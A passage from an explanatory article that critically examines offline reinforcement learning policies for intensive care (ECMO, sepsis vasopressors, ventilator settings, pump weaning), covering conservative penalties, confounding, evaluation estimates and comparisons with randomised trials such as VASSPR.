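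Something similar could happen on ECMO. If clinicians lower the blood flow when they see a complication that the records omit, lower flow will be associated with worse outcomes. A policy might then avoid lowering the flow for children who need it lowered. A higher threshold would make the estimated effect of lower flow more precise, but it would not remove the bias.

Even falling back on the clinicians' frequencies can do harm. Suppose that the drug lowers mortality from 60% to 50% among the severely ill, but raises it from 20% to 30% among the others. The groups are equally large, and clinicians again treat 90% of the first and 10% of the second:

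clinicians: 0.5 × 51% + 0.5 × 21% = 36%

random half treated: 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 25% = 40%

The records show only that half of the patients received the drug. A policy that copied this frequency would give the drug to a random half and cause four more deaths per 100 patients than the clinicians' own choices would. SPIBB's guarantee would be relative to this random policy, because its proof assumes that the state contains everything the baseline policy responds to. When the data don't support a recommendation, leaving the decision to the clinician is safer than imitating the clinician's frequencies.

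### Copied errors and excluded treatments

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* argues that methods that restrict only the choice of action imitate clinicians' preference for short-term results and make it harder to discover better long-term treatment. This objection is strongest when all clinicians share a bad habit, because the records then contain no alternative. Where practice varies, a policy with a support limit can still correct clinicians' usual choices. In the invented cluster, the policy moved from the clinicians' usual choice to one they had made only 17% of the time.

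The limit also excludes treatments that might be better. "Decrease" could have a true value of +1 in that cluster, in which case the limited policy misses most of the benefit. But three hours of records cannot show whether a rarely used treatment is good or only looked good by chance. Lowering the threshold would allow both kinds, so finding out requires new evidence, such as a trial.

The same paper points out that restricting actions does not control the states they lead to. This matters for ECMO because each action is a change to a setting, not a fixed value. Six consecutive increases in blood flow, each of more than 10 mL per kilogram per minute, would add up to more than 60. Each increase could be common enough in the records to be allowed, even if no child's flow had ever risen that far. The new state would still be assigned to the nearest cluster, however much it differed from those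 of the children in that cluster.

Some recorded practices are dangerous to copy. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, a paper for the 2026 symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association, uses the term "toxic mimicry" for a policy that reduces support when guidelines call for more. A policy may do this, for example, because it has copied the withdrawal of vasopressors from patients in comfort care. To detect toxic mimicry, the researchers alter measurements in a patient's record and check whether the policy's recommendation changes in the direction that sepsis guidelines require.

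One test compared two neural networks trained on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. As lactate rose, a sign of failing circulation, the first network recommended lower vasopressor doses, whereas the second responded as the guidelines advise. The second network was trained with restricted actions, reweighted records and conservative Q-learning, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

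This audit can catch a dangerous pattern without estimating outcomes, but it finds only errors that the guidelines already rule out. Raising lactate while leaving related measurements unchanged can also create a patient unlike any in the records. The paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that FQE measures only imitation and cannot detect toxic mimicry. FQE estimates outcomes, so if most patients died after doctors withdrew the drug, it could give withdrawal a low value, although that value would not show whether withdrawal had caused the deaths.

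Under the support rule, the policy can reject withdrawals because of their poor outcomes only if they are common enough to reach the threshold. Otherwise, it keeps them at the clinicians' frequency. In the invented cluster, the policy would lower the setting in 3% of hours for every child in that state, even if all three recorded decreases were for a dying child. Laroche and colleagues also tested a version of SPIBB that can reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. This version could drop the withdrawals and performed better in most of their simulations, but it has no safety guarantee.

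### A language model that proposes doses

The policy in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* follows clinical practice more loosely. A language model trained on clinicians' choices assigns a probability to each of the 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The system samples eight proposals according to these probabilities and removes any whose two Q-value estimates differ too much. If this would remove all eight, it keeps them all. It then recommends the remaining proposal with the highest Q-value.

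The system requires no minimum number of precedents, so it can recommend a combination that clinicians never used in that state. In the invented ECMO cluster, if the system drew eight choices at the clinicians' frequencies, the probability of drawing "decrease" at least once would be 1 − 0.97⁸, or 22%. Since "decrease" has the highest Q-value, the system would then recommend it unless the two estimates differed too much. The study's system makes rare choices less likely before drawing, which would reduce the 22% to about 6%, still twice the 3% rate at which clinicians chose "decrease".

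On real patients, the policy also departed widely from practice. For 47% of recorded decisions, its probability of giving the actual dose was more than 20 times higher or lower than the clinicians' estimated probability. In most of these cases, the policy would probably have given the recorded dose very rarely. Choosing the combination with the highest Q-value from all 25 raised the 47% to 92%, with almost the same FQE score. Drawing proposals from a model of clinicians therefore kept the policy closer to practice with little loss in estimated performance, but large departures were still common.

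The policy's main estimated value was 0.881, on a scale where a patient who survives an average stay scores about 0.92. If that estimate were right, about 98% of patients would survive under the policy, compared with the 85% who did. The policy's effective sample size of 1.9 is far too small to support such a large improvement.

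## Ventilator settings and penalties on unfamiliar choices

Under the support rule in the ECMO study, one more hour of records can make a forbidden action allowed. Conservative Q-learning replaces this cut-off with a gradual penalty. The less often clinicians chose a treatment in a given state, the better its results have to look before the policy recommends it. Like the support rule, the penalty addresses extrapolation error but not confounding. Researchers have applied conservative Q-learning to the settings of mechanical ventilators, which breathe for patients whose lungs cannot do enough on their own.

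### What a ventilator policy chooses

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy called DeepVent to choose three ventilator settings every four hours. The first is tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, measured per kilogram of the patient's ideal weight. The second is PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs after the patient breathes out, to stop them collapsing. The third is the concentration of oxygen, which is 21% in ordinary air.

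Patients need enough air and oxygen to survive, but too much of either does damage. Kondrup and colleagues give 4–8 mL/kg as the usual best range for tidal volume and link volumes above 15 mL/kg to lung injury and death. For a person with an ideal weight of 70 kg, the usual range is 280–560 mL per breath, and 15 mL/kg is just over a litre. Physicians commonly start PEEP at 5 cmH₂O. Studies have associated high PEEP with inflammation and pneumothorax, in which air escapes from a lung and makes it collapse. High concentrations of oxygen can be toxic.

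DeepVent divides each of three ventilator settings into seven ranges, which makes 343 combinations. Physicians rarely used the highest volumes and pressures, but a neural network returns a Q-value for those too.

### How the penalty changes a Q-value

Ordinary Q-learning reduces the fitting error, which is the gap between the Q-value of a recorded treatment and its Bellman target. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, adds a second term:

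loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × [log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the treatment in the record, the sum runs over every possible treatment b, and α is the strength of the penalty. The algorithm adjusts the Q-values to reduce the average of this loss over the records. Reducing the logarithm lowers all the Q-values, the highest ones most. Because Q(s, a) is subtracted, reducing the loss also pushes up the Q-values of treatments that clinicians gave.

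Suppose that two ventilator settings both have a Q-value of 0.20 in some state, and that clinicians used them 97% and 3% of the time. The penalty's gradient for each setting is the share that a policy based on the Q-values would give it, minus the clinicians' share. With equal Q-values, the policy's share is 0.5 for both:

common setting: 0.5 − 0.97 = −0.47

rare setting: 0.5 − 0.03 = +0.47

Training moves each Q-value against its gradient. With α = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the common setting rises to 0.247 and the rare one falls to 0.153. The policy's share for the rare setting is now 48%, so the next change is slightly smaller. The penalty alone would keep changing the Q-values until the policy's shares matched the clinicians'.

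The fitting error pulls both values back towards their targets, so they stop moving apart sooner. If both targets are 0.20, the common setting settles at about 0.23 and the rare one at about −0.67. The rare setting moves much further because only 3% of the records use it, which makes the pull towards its target weaker. Its patients did just as well as the others, so −0.67 is much too low, but the method is designed to avoid overestimating rare treatments even if it underestimates them.

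Kondrup and colleagues describe a simpler penalty that uses the plain average of all the Q-values instead of the logarithm. The first step in this example is the same, but the penalty's downward effect on the rare setting's Q-value does not weaken as that value falls.

### How strong should it be?

The same two-setting example shows how much better a rare setting has to look before the policy chooses it. DeepVent's final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. For a final decision with that reward, these are the advantages in observed survival that a rare setting needs at the strengths Kondrup and colleagues tried:

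| α | Setting used 3% of the time | Setting used 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 81 percentage points | 22 percentage points |
| 0.5, 1 or 2 | cannot win | cannot win |

At the higher strengths, the penalty effectively bans rare settings, but at the lowest, the policy can still choose one because of a few lucky outcomes. Suppose 55% of the 97 patients on the common setting survive, and all three on the rare setting do. The rare setting looks 45 percentage points better, so the policy chooses it at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.1. If the two settings were equally good, all three patients on the rare setting would still survive about one time in six. A hard minimum of five uses would have excluded the rare setting.

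With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, 30 would have received the rare setting. If all 30 survived, that would be strong evidence in its favour, and a hard limit would allow it. The penalty at α = 0.1 would still reject it, because the penalty depends on the clinicians' percentages and not the number of patients. The same penalty strength can thus be too weak for a small data set and too strong for a large one.

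Researchers cannot choose α by testing several values on patients, and copying a value from another study is risky because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. If survival and death scored +100 and −100, as they did for the AI Clinician, the 3% setting would need a survival advantage of less than one percentage point at α = 0.1.

These figures apply when each Q-value can change independently. In a neural network, changing one Q-value also changes those for similar patients and settings, so no formula gives the required advantage.

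### DeepVent's recommendations

Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent on the first 72 hours of ventilation in MIMIC-III. They built it on a double deep Q-network, an algorithm that uses two networks to reduce overestimation, and compared it with that algorithm. The main difference between the two is that DeepVent penalizes unfamiliar treatments.

The DeepVent paper reports the recommendations in charts and words, without percentages. Most of DeepVent's tidal volumes were between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg, whereas the unpenalised network often recommended more than 15. DeepVent mostly chose a PEEP of 0–5 cmH₂O, as physicians did, while the unpenalised network's choices were spread up to 15, including high settings that physicians seldom chose. For oxygen, DeepVent used the physicians' usual ranges of 35–50% and above 55%, and the unpenalised network often chose ranges that physicians rarely used.

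This is good evidence that the penalty prevents extreme recommendations, but weaker evidence that the recommendations are safe, because a setting inside the usual range can still be wrong for the patient. Kondrup and colleagues write that the best settings differ between patients and are often unknown.

Policies that stay within the usual ranges can still recommend different settings. VentAI, an earlier policy that Peine, Hallawa and colleagues described in 2021 in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, chose values for the same three settings as DeepVent and also learned from MIMIC-III. It recommended tidal volumes of 5–7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as clinicians used them, which agrees with DeepVent. But it also recommended a PEEP of 7–9 cmH₂O 54% more often than clinicians did, while DeepVent mostly stayed at 5 or below. Both policies had a higher estimated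 value than physicians' decisions.

Confounding could have influenced DeepVent's choice of settings. Its state includes the patient's blood oxygen saturation but not the current ventilator settings. A saturation of 94% is reassuring in a patient breathing 30% oxygen but alarming in one breathing 90%, yet the two patients can have similar states. The state also includes a general organ-failure score, but this captures only some of the difference. Physicians give more oxygen and pressure to the sicker patient, so confounding by indication can make high settings look harmful. Adding the current settings to the state would help, and the hospital had recorded them.

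### DeepVent's estimated value

Kondrup and colleagues used FQE for the learned policies and the actual outcomes for the physicians. They trained FQE on the final reward alone, so that the version of DeepVent with an extra reward for short-term improvement had no built-in advantage:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Copy of the physicians' choices | 0.572 |
| DeepVent without the short-term reward | 0.729 |
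| DeepVent | 0.743 |

Without discounting, 0.502 corresponds to 25% of patients dying within 90 days and 0.743 to 13%. Halving mortality by adjusting three settings would be extraordinary. Part of the gain seems to come from the method, since the policy in the second row, trained only to copy the physicians, scores 0.07 higher than they do, which is over a quarter of DeepVent's advantage. Copying the most common choice may remove some physicians' mistakes, but FQE may also score too high.

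FQE overestimated the unpenalised network, as Kondrup and colleagues recognise, giving it a value above 1 when no patient can score more than 1. Anyone who chose the penalty strength with the highest FQE value would therefore have chosen no penalty. Kondrup and colleagues chose α = 0.1 after trying several values, but do not report which measure they based the choice on. DeepVent's FQE value is below 1, as a correct estimate must be, but it could still have a large error.

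The discount factor makes the claimed effect on survival harder to believe. The search selected 0.75, so at the start of a 72-hour stay of 18 intervals, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075. The evaluation must have used a much higher factor, or the values in the table would be far smaller. In the two-setting example with α = 0.1, a policy rewarded only for survival would begin such a stay with the setting clinicians used 60% of the time, even if the other setting saved every patient. DeepVent's resemblance to physicians may therefore come mostly from the penalty rather than from evidence about survival in the records.

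The short-term reward adds information at each interval. It is the change in a modified APACHE II score, in which higher numbers mean a sicker patient. The printed formula rewards an increase in that score. This is probably a misprint, because the authors say the reward is meant to encourage improvement.

DeepVent's developers also tested it on patients who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1%, about a quarter of the total. Its recommendations and estimated value hardly changed, and they concluded that it was "highly reliable" on unfamiliar data. But these patients came from the same hospital as the rest, and the paper does not mention removing them from the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable DeepVent would be for patients elsewhere.

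### Ventilator policies after DeepVent

Later studies have tried to fix several weaknesses of DeepVent (2022). *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) argues that distribution shift "remains largely unaddressed" in DeepVent and similar systems. It adds conformal prediction, a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a recommendation. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) address the mix of continuous settings and settings with only a few options. Dividing a continuous setting into seven ranges is crude, since 5.1 and 7.4 mL/kg count as the same tidal volume.

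Other researchers have built simulated patients, which would let them test a policy directly. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo predict what happens next from the most similar recorded patients who received the same action. Such a simulator has the same gaps as the records. A model based on how lungs work could predict the effect of a tidal volume that no patient received, if its equations still hold at that volume. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) check their policy on digital twins, which are computer models that stand in for real patients.

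The newest system is VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. It learns from recorded patients by offline reinforcement learning and also takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences, as Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The study included 4,296 adults:

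| Patients | Number | Difference in ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3,002 | – |
| Internal test, Seoul National University Hospital | 283 | +5.0 |
| External test, Mayo Clinic | 1,011 | +3.1 |

Ventilator-free days are usually the days in a fixed period, often 28 days, on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator. The reported differences are between patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations and patients whose care was further from them, after weighting for recorded patient characteristics. Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, points out that agreement with the recommendations may be more common in patients who were easier to treat. All concordance comparisons have this weakness. FQE also gave VentPilot a higher estimated value than the clinicians, but that estimate is in units of the reward and cannot be converted into the 5.0 days.

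Preferences could help with rare settings, because a doctor can reject a tidal volume of 15 mL/kg without any record of what it did to similar patients. They could also build doctors' current habits into the policy. Bihorac's account does not cover how VentPilot treats settings that clinicians seldom used. The ventilator-free days would not reveal a problem with these settings, because outcomes cannot show the effect of a recommended setting that no patient received.

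### Keeping the patient in familiar territory

Conservative Q-learning applies its penalty only in states that appear in the records. A series of familiar choices can still take the patient to a state outside the records, as with the repeated increases in blood flow on ECMO. The records have no clinicians' choices to compare with the Q-values in that state.

"Guarded" methods also penalise unfamiliar states. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) includes a guarded version of conservative Q-learning in a benchmark for treatment policies, alongside the ordinary version and a network without a penalty. The guarded version lowers its estimates when either the state or the action has too little support. The benchmark uses simulated patients with sepsis or acutely low blood pressure, and reports the effect of treatment separately from the safety of the patient's course. For sepsis, the safety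 measure is lactate. Reporting the two separately is useful because a policy can improve the average outcome while taking some patients through dangerous states.

Wang and colleagues generate the records for offline learning from the simulator itself, so they can run each learned policy on simulated patients instead of relying on FQE. The benchmark is therefore a good test for extrapolation error, but a poor one for confounding if the simulated clinician acts only on recorded information, as in the insulin simulator. The simulator can also inherit confounding from the hospital records used to build it, and a policy would then score well by exploiting a false treatment effect. Wang and colleagues fit each patient's model to that patient's records alone, supplemented by equations from physiology, so the model's response to a drug the patient never received depends on those equations and on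 extrapolation.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to small pumps that help a failing heart. As the heart recovers, clinicians lower the pump level in steps before removing the device. The manufacturer suggests lowering it two levels at a time, but clinicians set the pace. The policy chooses among eight levels. Its reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility, and it is penalized for abrupt changes and given a bonus for lowering the level while the patient is stable. Records of unstable patients at low pump levels are scarce, presumably because clinicians avoid that situation.

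The researchers estimate how densely the records cover each combination of state and pump level, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = λ × (τ − log density)

The penalty applies to unfamiliar choices, those whose density is below the threshold τ, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is 2.3λ at a tenth of the threshold density and 4.6λ at a hundredth. At ten times the threshold density, it becomes a bonus of 2.3λ. This bonus could lead a policy to keep a patient at a well-documented level even when a less common one would be better.

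An alternative is to penalise combinations for which a model's predictions are uncertain. Tumay and colleagues object that such measures don't distinguish a lack of data from natural variation. Patients' blood pressure may respond unpredictably to a certain pump level even if the records contain thousands of examples, and a penalty on uncertainty would then discourage a level that clinicians know well. A penalty based on density avoids this problem because it depends on how common similar examples are in the records.

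An unusual patient has low density in the records whatever the treatment, so a density-based penalty can apply even to ordinary treatments. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) has the same problem. It adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning based on the distance to the ten nearest records. The penalty is calculated in advance for recorded decisions only, and about 70% of them receive some penalty. It can therefore make isolated examples count for less, but it does not directly lower the value of a treatment that nobody tried. On sepsis records, the penalty reduced overall agreement with clinicians from 69% to 64% and raised agreement near the end of the stay from 75% to 86%, but neither change shows whether patients would do better.

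Tumay and colleagues report that their method earned 28% more reward than other offline methods and scored 82.6% higher on clinical measures. These results come from a digital twin, a neural network trained on patient records to predict a patient's next state. They describe using the same digital twin to learn the policy and to score it. In a 2026 review of digital twins for such devices, Li and colleagues warn that a simulator cannot independently confirm a policy that researchers optimised against it.

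They also prove that the policy's true value is at least its penalised value in the digital twin, minus a margin. The proof assumes that the twin has a constant error everywhere, plus an error that grows only as the density falls. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, no policy can score above 100. A constant error of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2, adds 99 points to the margin. The guarantee therefore has little practical use unless the twin is almost perfect wherever data are plentiful.

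Confounding could easily make it less accurate than that. Tumay and colleagues note that patients on these pumps often receive surgery and drugs that the algorithm has no information about. If clinicians usually lower the pump level after starting a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, the records will contain many patients who did well at the lower level. The density penalty would treat the reduction as familiar, and the digital twin would predict a good result even for a patient who never received the drug.

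## Vasopressin in septic shock and tests at other hospitals

Some researchers have replaced the AI Clinician's grid of 25 dose combinations with a single decision. In the OVISS study (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, *JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues learned a rule for when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The rule starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%, and patients whose care matched the rule were less likely to die. In October 2026, a randomised trial called VASSPR found almost no difference in survival between earlier and later vasopressin.

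Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but they do not set a norepinephrine dose at which to add it. According to Medscape's *Vasopressin May Promote Lower Mortality in Septic Shock*, the guideline panel wrote that its members usually start vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25–0.5 µg/kg/min.

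### One decision an hour

Kalimouttou and colleagues learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospitals. They tested it first on 628 other UCSF patients and then on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals in three outside databases. One of the databases came from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC).

| Database | Patients | Given vasopressin by clinicians | Given vasopressin by the rule | Norepinephrine dose at clinicians' start | Norepinephrine dose at rule's start |
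|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF (learning) | 3,608 | 25% | – | 0.14 | – |
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 49% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

(Doses are medians in µg/kg/min.)

The researchers divided each stay into one-hour intervals, beginning an hour after the onset of shock and ending after 120 hours at the latest. The state contains 14 measurements, including blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The rule covers only whether to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or when to stop it.

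The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, lists the study's rewards. Death subtracts 20 points and each hour survived adds one. A fall in the SOFA score adds three, and improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose add one each. The review points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score for survival as one who dies after 44 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, about 22 points to 21. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, likewise warn that many small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death.

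### How much support the earlier starts had

The algorithm was fitted Q-iteration, and The Bottom Line objects that it had no penalty for choosing actions that clinicians never took in a given state. The lack of a penalty is less dangerous with two actions than with 25, but "start" is still rare. Each patient can start vasopressin only once, so the UCSF records contain 908 examples of starting, spread across the possible combinations of the 14 measurements.

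Clinicians had often started vasopressin at the norepinephrine doses typical of the rule. In the outside databases, they started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.17 or less in a quarter of 3,186 cases, or about 800, and the rule's median is 0.20. But the rule would also start vasopressin in about 2,200 patients at 0.08 or less, where there must be far fewer precedents. The rule's timing is close to clinicians', with a median start four hours after the onset of shock compared with their five. The rule differs more from practice in which patients receive vasopressin at all.

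Clinicians rarely followed the rule exactly. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. If these patients all come from the outside databases, as the surrounding figures do, clinicians followed only 4% of the rule's 8,884 recommended starts to the hour. Another 509 patients never received the drug, and the rule never recommended it for them. In total, 847 patients (8%) received care that followed the rule throughout. An hour's difference may not matter much medically, so 8% probably understates how similar the care was, but strict importance sampling gives all other patients a weight of zero.

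Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated by weighted importance sampling that the rule scored 31 points more than clinicians did (95% interval 15 to 52). The scale is unclear, because the gain for mortality alone was 29 points and the penalty for death is only 20. On the 628 UCSF patients the gain was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues do not report an effective sample size. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, use it to judge such estimates when a policy differs greatly from practice.

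The researchers also got similar results when they repeated their analysis on patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it. This excludes patients whom clinicians never considered suitable, but it does not show how many similar patients had started the drug at the rule's lowest doses. The Bottom Line adds that the researchers capped the largest weights but did not report how many.

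### The concordance comparison, step by step

Kalimouttou and colleagues got the mortality result from a concordance comparison, the method also used for VentPilot's ventilator-free days, but they compared individual hours. Suppose the rule says to start vasopressin in hour 4 and the doctor starts it in hour 7. The patient's care matches the rule in hours 1 to 3 and differs from it in hours 4 to 6. A regression then compares the odds of death between matching and non-matching hours at the same time since shock began.

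To adjust for recorded differences between patients, the researchers weighted each hour by the inverse of the probability that the patient would receive the treatment they got. After weighting, the odds of death with matching care were 0.81 times the odds with non-matching care (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients died with non-matching care, this ratio would correspond to about 35% with matching care.

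Comparing hours avoids a serious error. Suppose that vasopressin has no effect and the rule recommends it for 100 patients in hour 4. Ten die before then. Of the other 90, half receive the drug in hour 4 and half never do, and nine in each half die later. Sorting whole patients by whether they received the drug on time gives:

received on time: 9 deaths / 45 patients = 20%

did not: (9 + 10) deaths / 55 patients = 35%

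The drug looks effective because patients had to live long enough to receive it, a problem called immortal time bias. In the hourly comparison, the ten early deaths fall in hours when the doctor and the rule agreed, and from hour 4 onwards there are nine deaths on each side. A little bias can remain if a patient dies after the doctor orders the drug but before the infusion starts.

Severity is harder to deal with. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) compared patients whose care followed one hospital's protocol with patients whose care did not. The protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 and withhold it below that. Hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not, and the difference persisted after adjustment for organ failure and other measures. Yet half of the vasopressin starts under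 the OVISS rule come at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or below, where this protocol would withhold the drug. Both rules were associated with lower mortality, even though they give opposite advice for many patients.

De Nadal's study suggests how this can happen. Of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol, about 63 never reached the norepinephrine threshold or received vasopressin, so they were probably the least ill. Of the 57 patients not treated according to the protocol, 38 reached the threshold but did not receive vasopressin. De Nadal warns that confounding by indication and time-related bias may remain, and the estimates are imprecise because the study included only 155 patients.

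In OVISS, confounding by indication would make matching care look worse, because the rule usually recommends vasopressin. Decisions not to prolong life would make matching care look better, because deaths without vasopressin are usually counted under non-matching care. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may indicate closer monitoring. A team that starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner, and the data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

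### Checks for unrecorded causes

The E-value for the mortality result is 1.46. An unrecorded cause could therefore explain the whole association if it changed the likelihood of both matching care and death by a factor of 1.46, in the right directions. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the end of the interval nearest to no effect. Murray and colleagues conclude that relatively small unobserved differences could have influenced the result. Faster treatment of the infection could plausibly be one.

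The researchers also ran two tests that should show no association if the analysis is sound. In the first, they changed the outcome from death to whether death occurred in an odd or even hour, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can reveal some errors in the analysis but can detect little confounding. Sicker patients die more often in both odd and even hours, so the test should show no association even if differences in severity have badly distorted the main comparison.

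In the second, they evaluated a rule that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Matching it had no clear association with mortality either (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more informative, because a general tendency for attentive teams to start early should have made this rule look good too. But it also casts doubt on the idea that earlier vasopressin saves lives, since starting at two hours should then have shown some benefit.

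The researchers added characteristics of the hospitals and intensive-care units to the analysis of UPMC patients to account for differences between hospitals. The odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. They call this consistent with the main result. The effect is in the same direction, but the interval now includes 1, so the possibility of no effect can't be ruled out.

The association was also not significant with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 (odds ratio 0.91, 0.79 to 1.11). This change cuts the time for a reward to lose half its value from about 69 hours to about 14. Using two-hour intervals or giving the parts of the reward equal weights also made the association non-significant. These results do not disprove the benefit, but researchers have no firm medical basis for preferring the settings that produced the significant result.

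The finding on kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, is more doubtful. When care matched the policy, the odds of needing the therapy were 0.47 times as high, with an interval of only 0.46 to 0.49. An interval that narrow would require more than 8,000 independent events, but fewer than 2,000 patients in the outside databases received the therapy. The analysis may have counted repeated hours of therapy in one patient as separate events. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of renal replacement therapy* (2026) found no such benefit in patients with cirrhosis, and the result was the same in a second database. Not all of those patients had sepsis, so the studies are not directly comparable.

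### What other hospitals can reveal

External validation, which tests a rule on records from elsewhere, can show whether a result depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or habits. UCSF clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14, compared with 0.60 at UPMC. A rule learned at UCSF and applied at UPMC could simply reproduce the UCSF doctors' preference for starting vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because UCSF doctors gave vasopressin to only a quarter of their patients.

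The association with mortality had the same direction in all three outside databases, so it is less likely to be due to chance or to something peculiar to UCSF. This agreement is much weaker evidence against confounding. In the earlier example with an unrecorded sign of severe illness, withholding the drug increased deaths, but recorded mortality was 24% without it and 46% with it. Care that matched the harmful policy therefore had an odds ratio for death of 0.37. If doctors at 200 hospitals responded to the sign in the same way, the records from all 200 would appear to support the harmful policy.

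If a hospital assigned the drug by coin toss, the mistake would show up in its records, because mortality would be 30% among treated patients and 40% among untreated ones. Records from other hospitals are therefore most useful when doctors there treat for different reasons, rather than just at different rates. The OVISS hospitals differed widely in how often and at what dose they started vasopressin, and some of that variation must come from habit. But doctors at all of them probably responded in much the same way when a patient was getting worse or when a decision was made to stop life support.

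*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) acknowledges this limit for another sepsis policy, one for steroid treatment. The developers used several databases and conservative Q-learning, but still list confounding and the way doctors select patients for treatment among the remaining problems.

Outside databases can also differ for reasons unrelated to care, such as which data they include. Time since the onset of shock had the most influence on when the OVISS rule recommended vasopressin. MIMIC-IV and eICU contain only data from intensive care, so a patient who went into shock in the emergency department may seem to have done so hours later. Murray and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably identify septic shock in these two databases. Ventilation is another of the rule's inputs, and the article lists 9% of MIMIC-IV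 patients as ever having been on a ventilator, compared with 75% at UPMC. A gap that large probably reflects differences in recording as well as in illness.

### The randomised evidence

Earlier trials randomised patients to vasopressin or norepinephrine but did not test the OVISS rule. The largest, VASST, had 778 patients and found no difference in 28-day mortality. NEJM Clinician reports that patients in its vasopressin group waited an average of 11.9 hours for the study drug after qualifying for the trial, far longer than the rule's four hours after the onset of shock. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a possible benefit among VASST patients with less severe shock, but the difference between the severity groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

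Another trial, VANISH, started vasopressin sooner and also found no difference in 28-day mortality, although fewer patients on vasopressin needed kidney replacement therapy. Medscape describes a third trial, published only as an abstract, of 387 patients already on low doses of norepinephrine. Mortality was 34.0% with added vasopressin and 42.3% without it. The reported p-value is 0.03, but these rates would give about 0.09 if the two groups were the same size.

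Murray and colleagues consider the OVISS result larger than expected. They cite a pooled estimate for vasopressin and similar drugs, in which treated patients had 0.95 times the risk of death (0.87 to 1.04). If 40% of patients die with non-matching care, the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside that interval. The OVISS estimate therefore looks optimistic compared with the older trials, but they don't rule it out.

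The VASSPR trial compared a recommendation to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with a recommendation to wait until 0.4. It ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis*. The trial randomised hospitals, not individual patients, and according to the University of Aberdeen each hospital switched between the strategies. A doctor's impression of a patient therefore did not influence which strategy applied.

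HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) gives the main results for 3,959 patients, which can be set beside the OVISS figures:

| | VASSPR, lower threshold | VASSPR, higher threshold | OVISS rule | OVISS clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given vasopressin | 68.0% | 42.7% | 87% | 31% |
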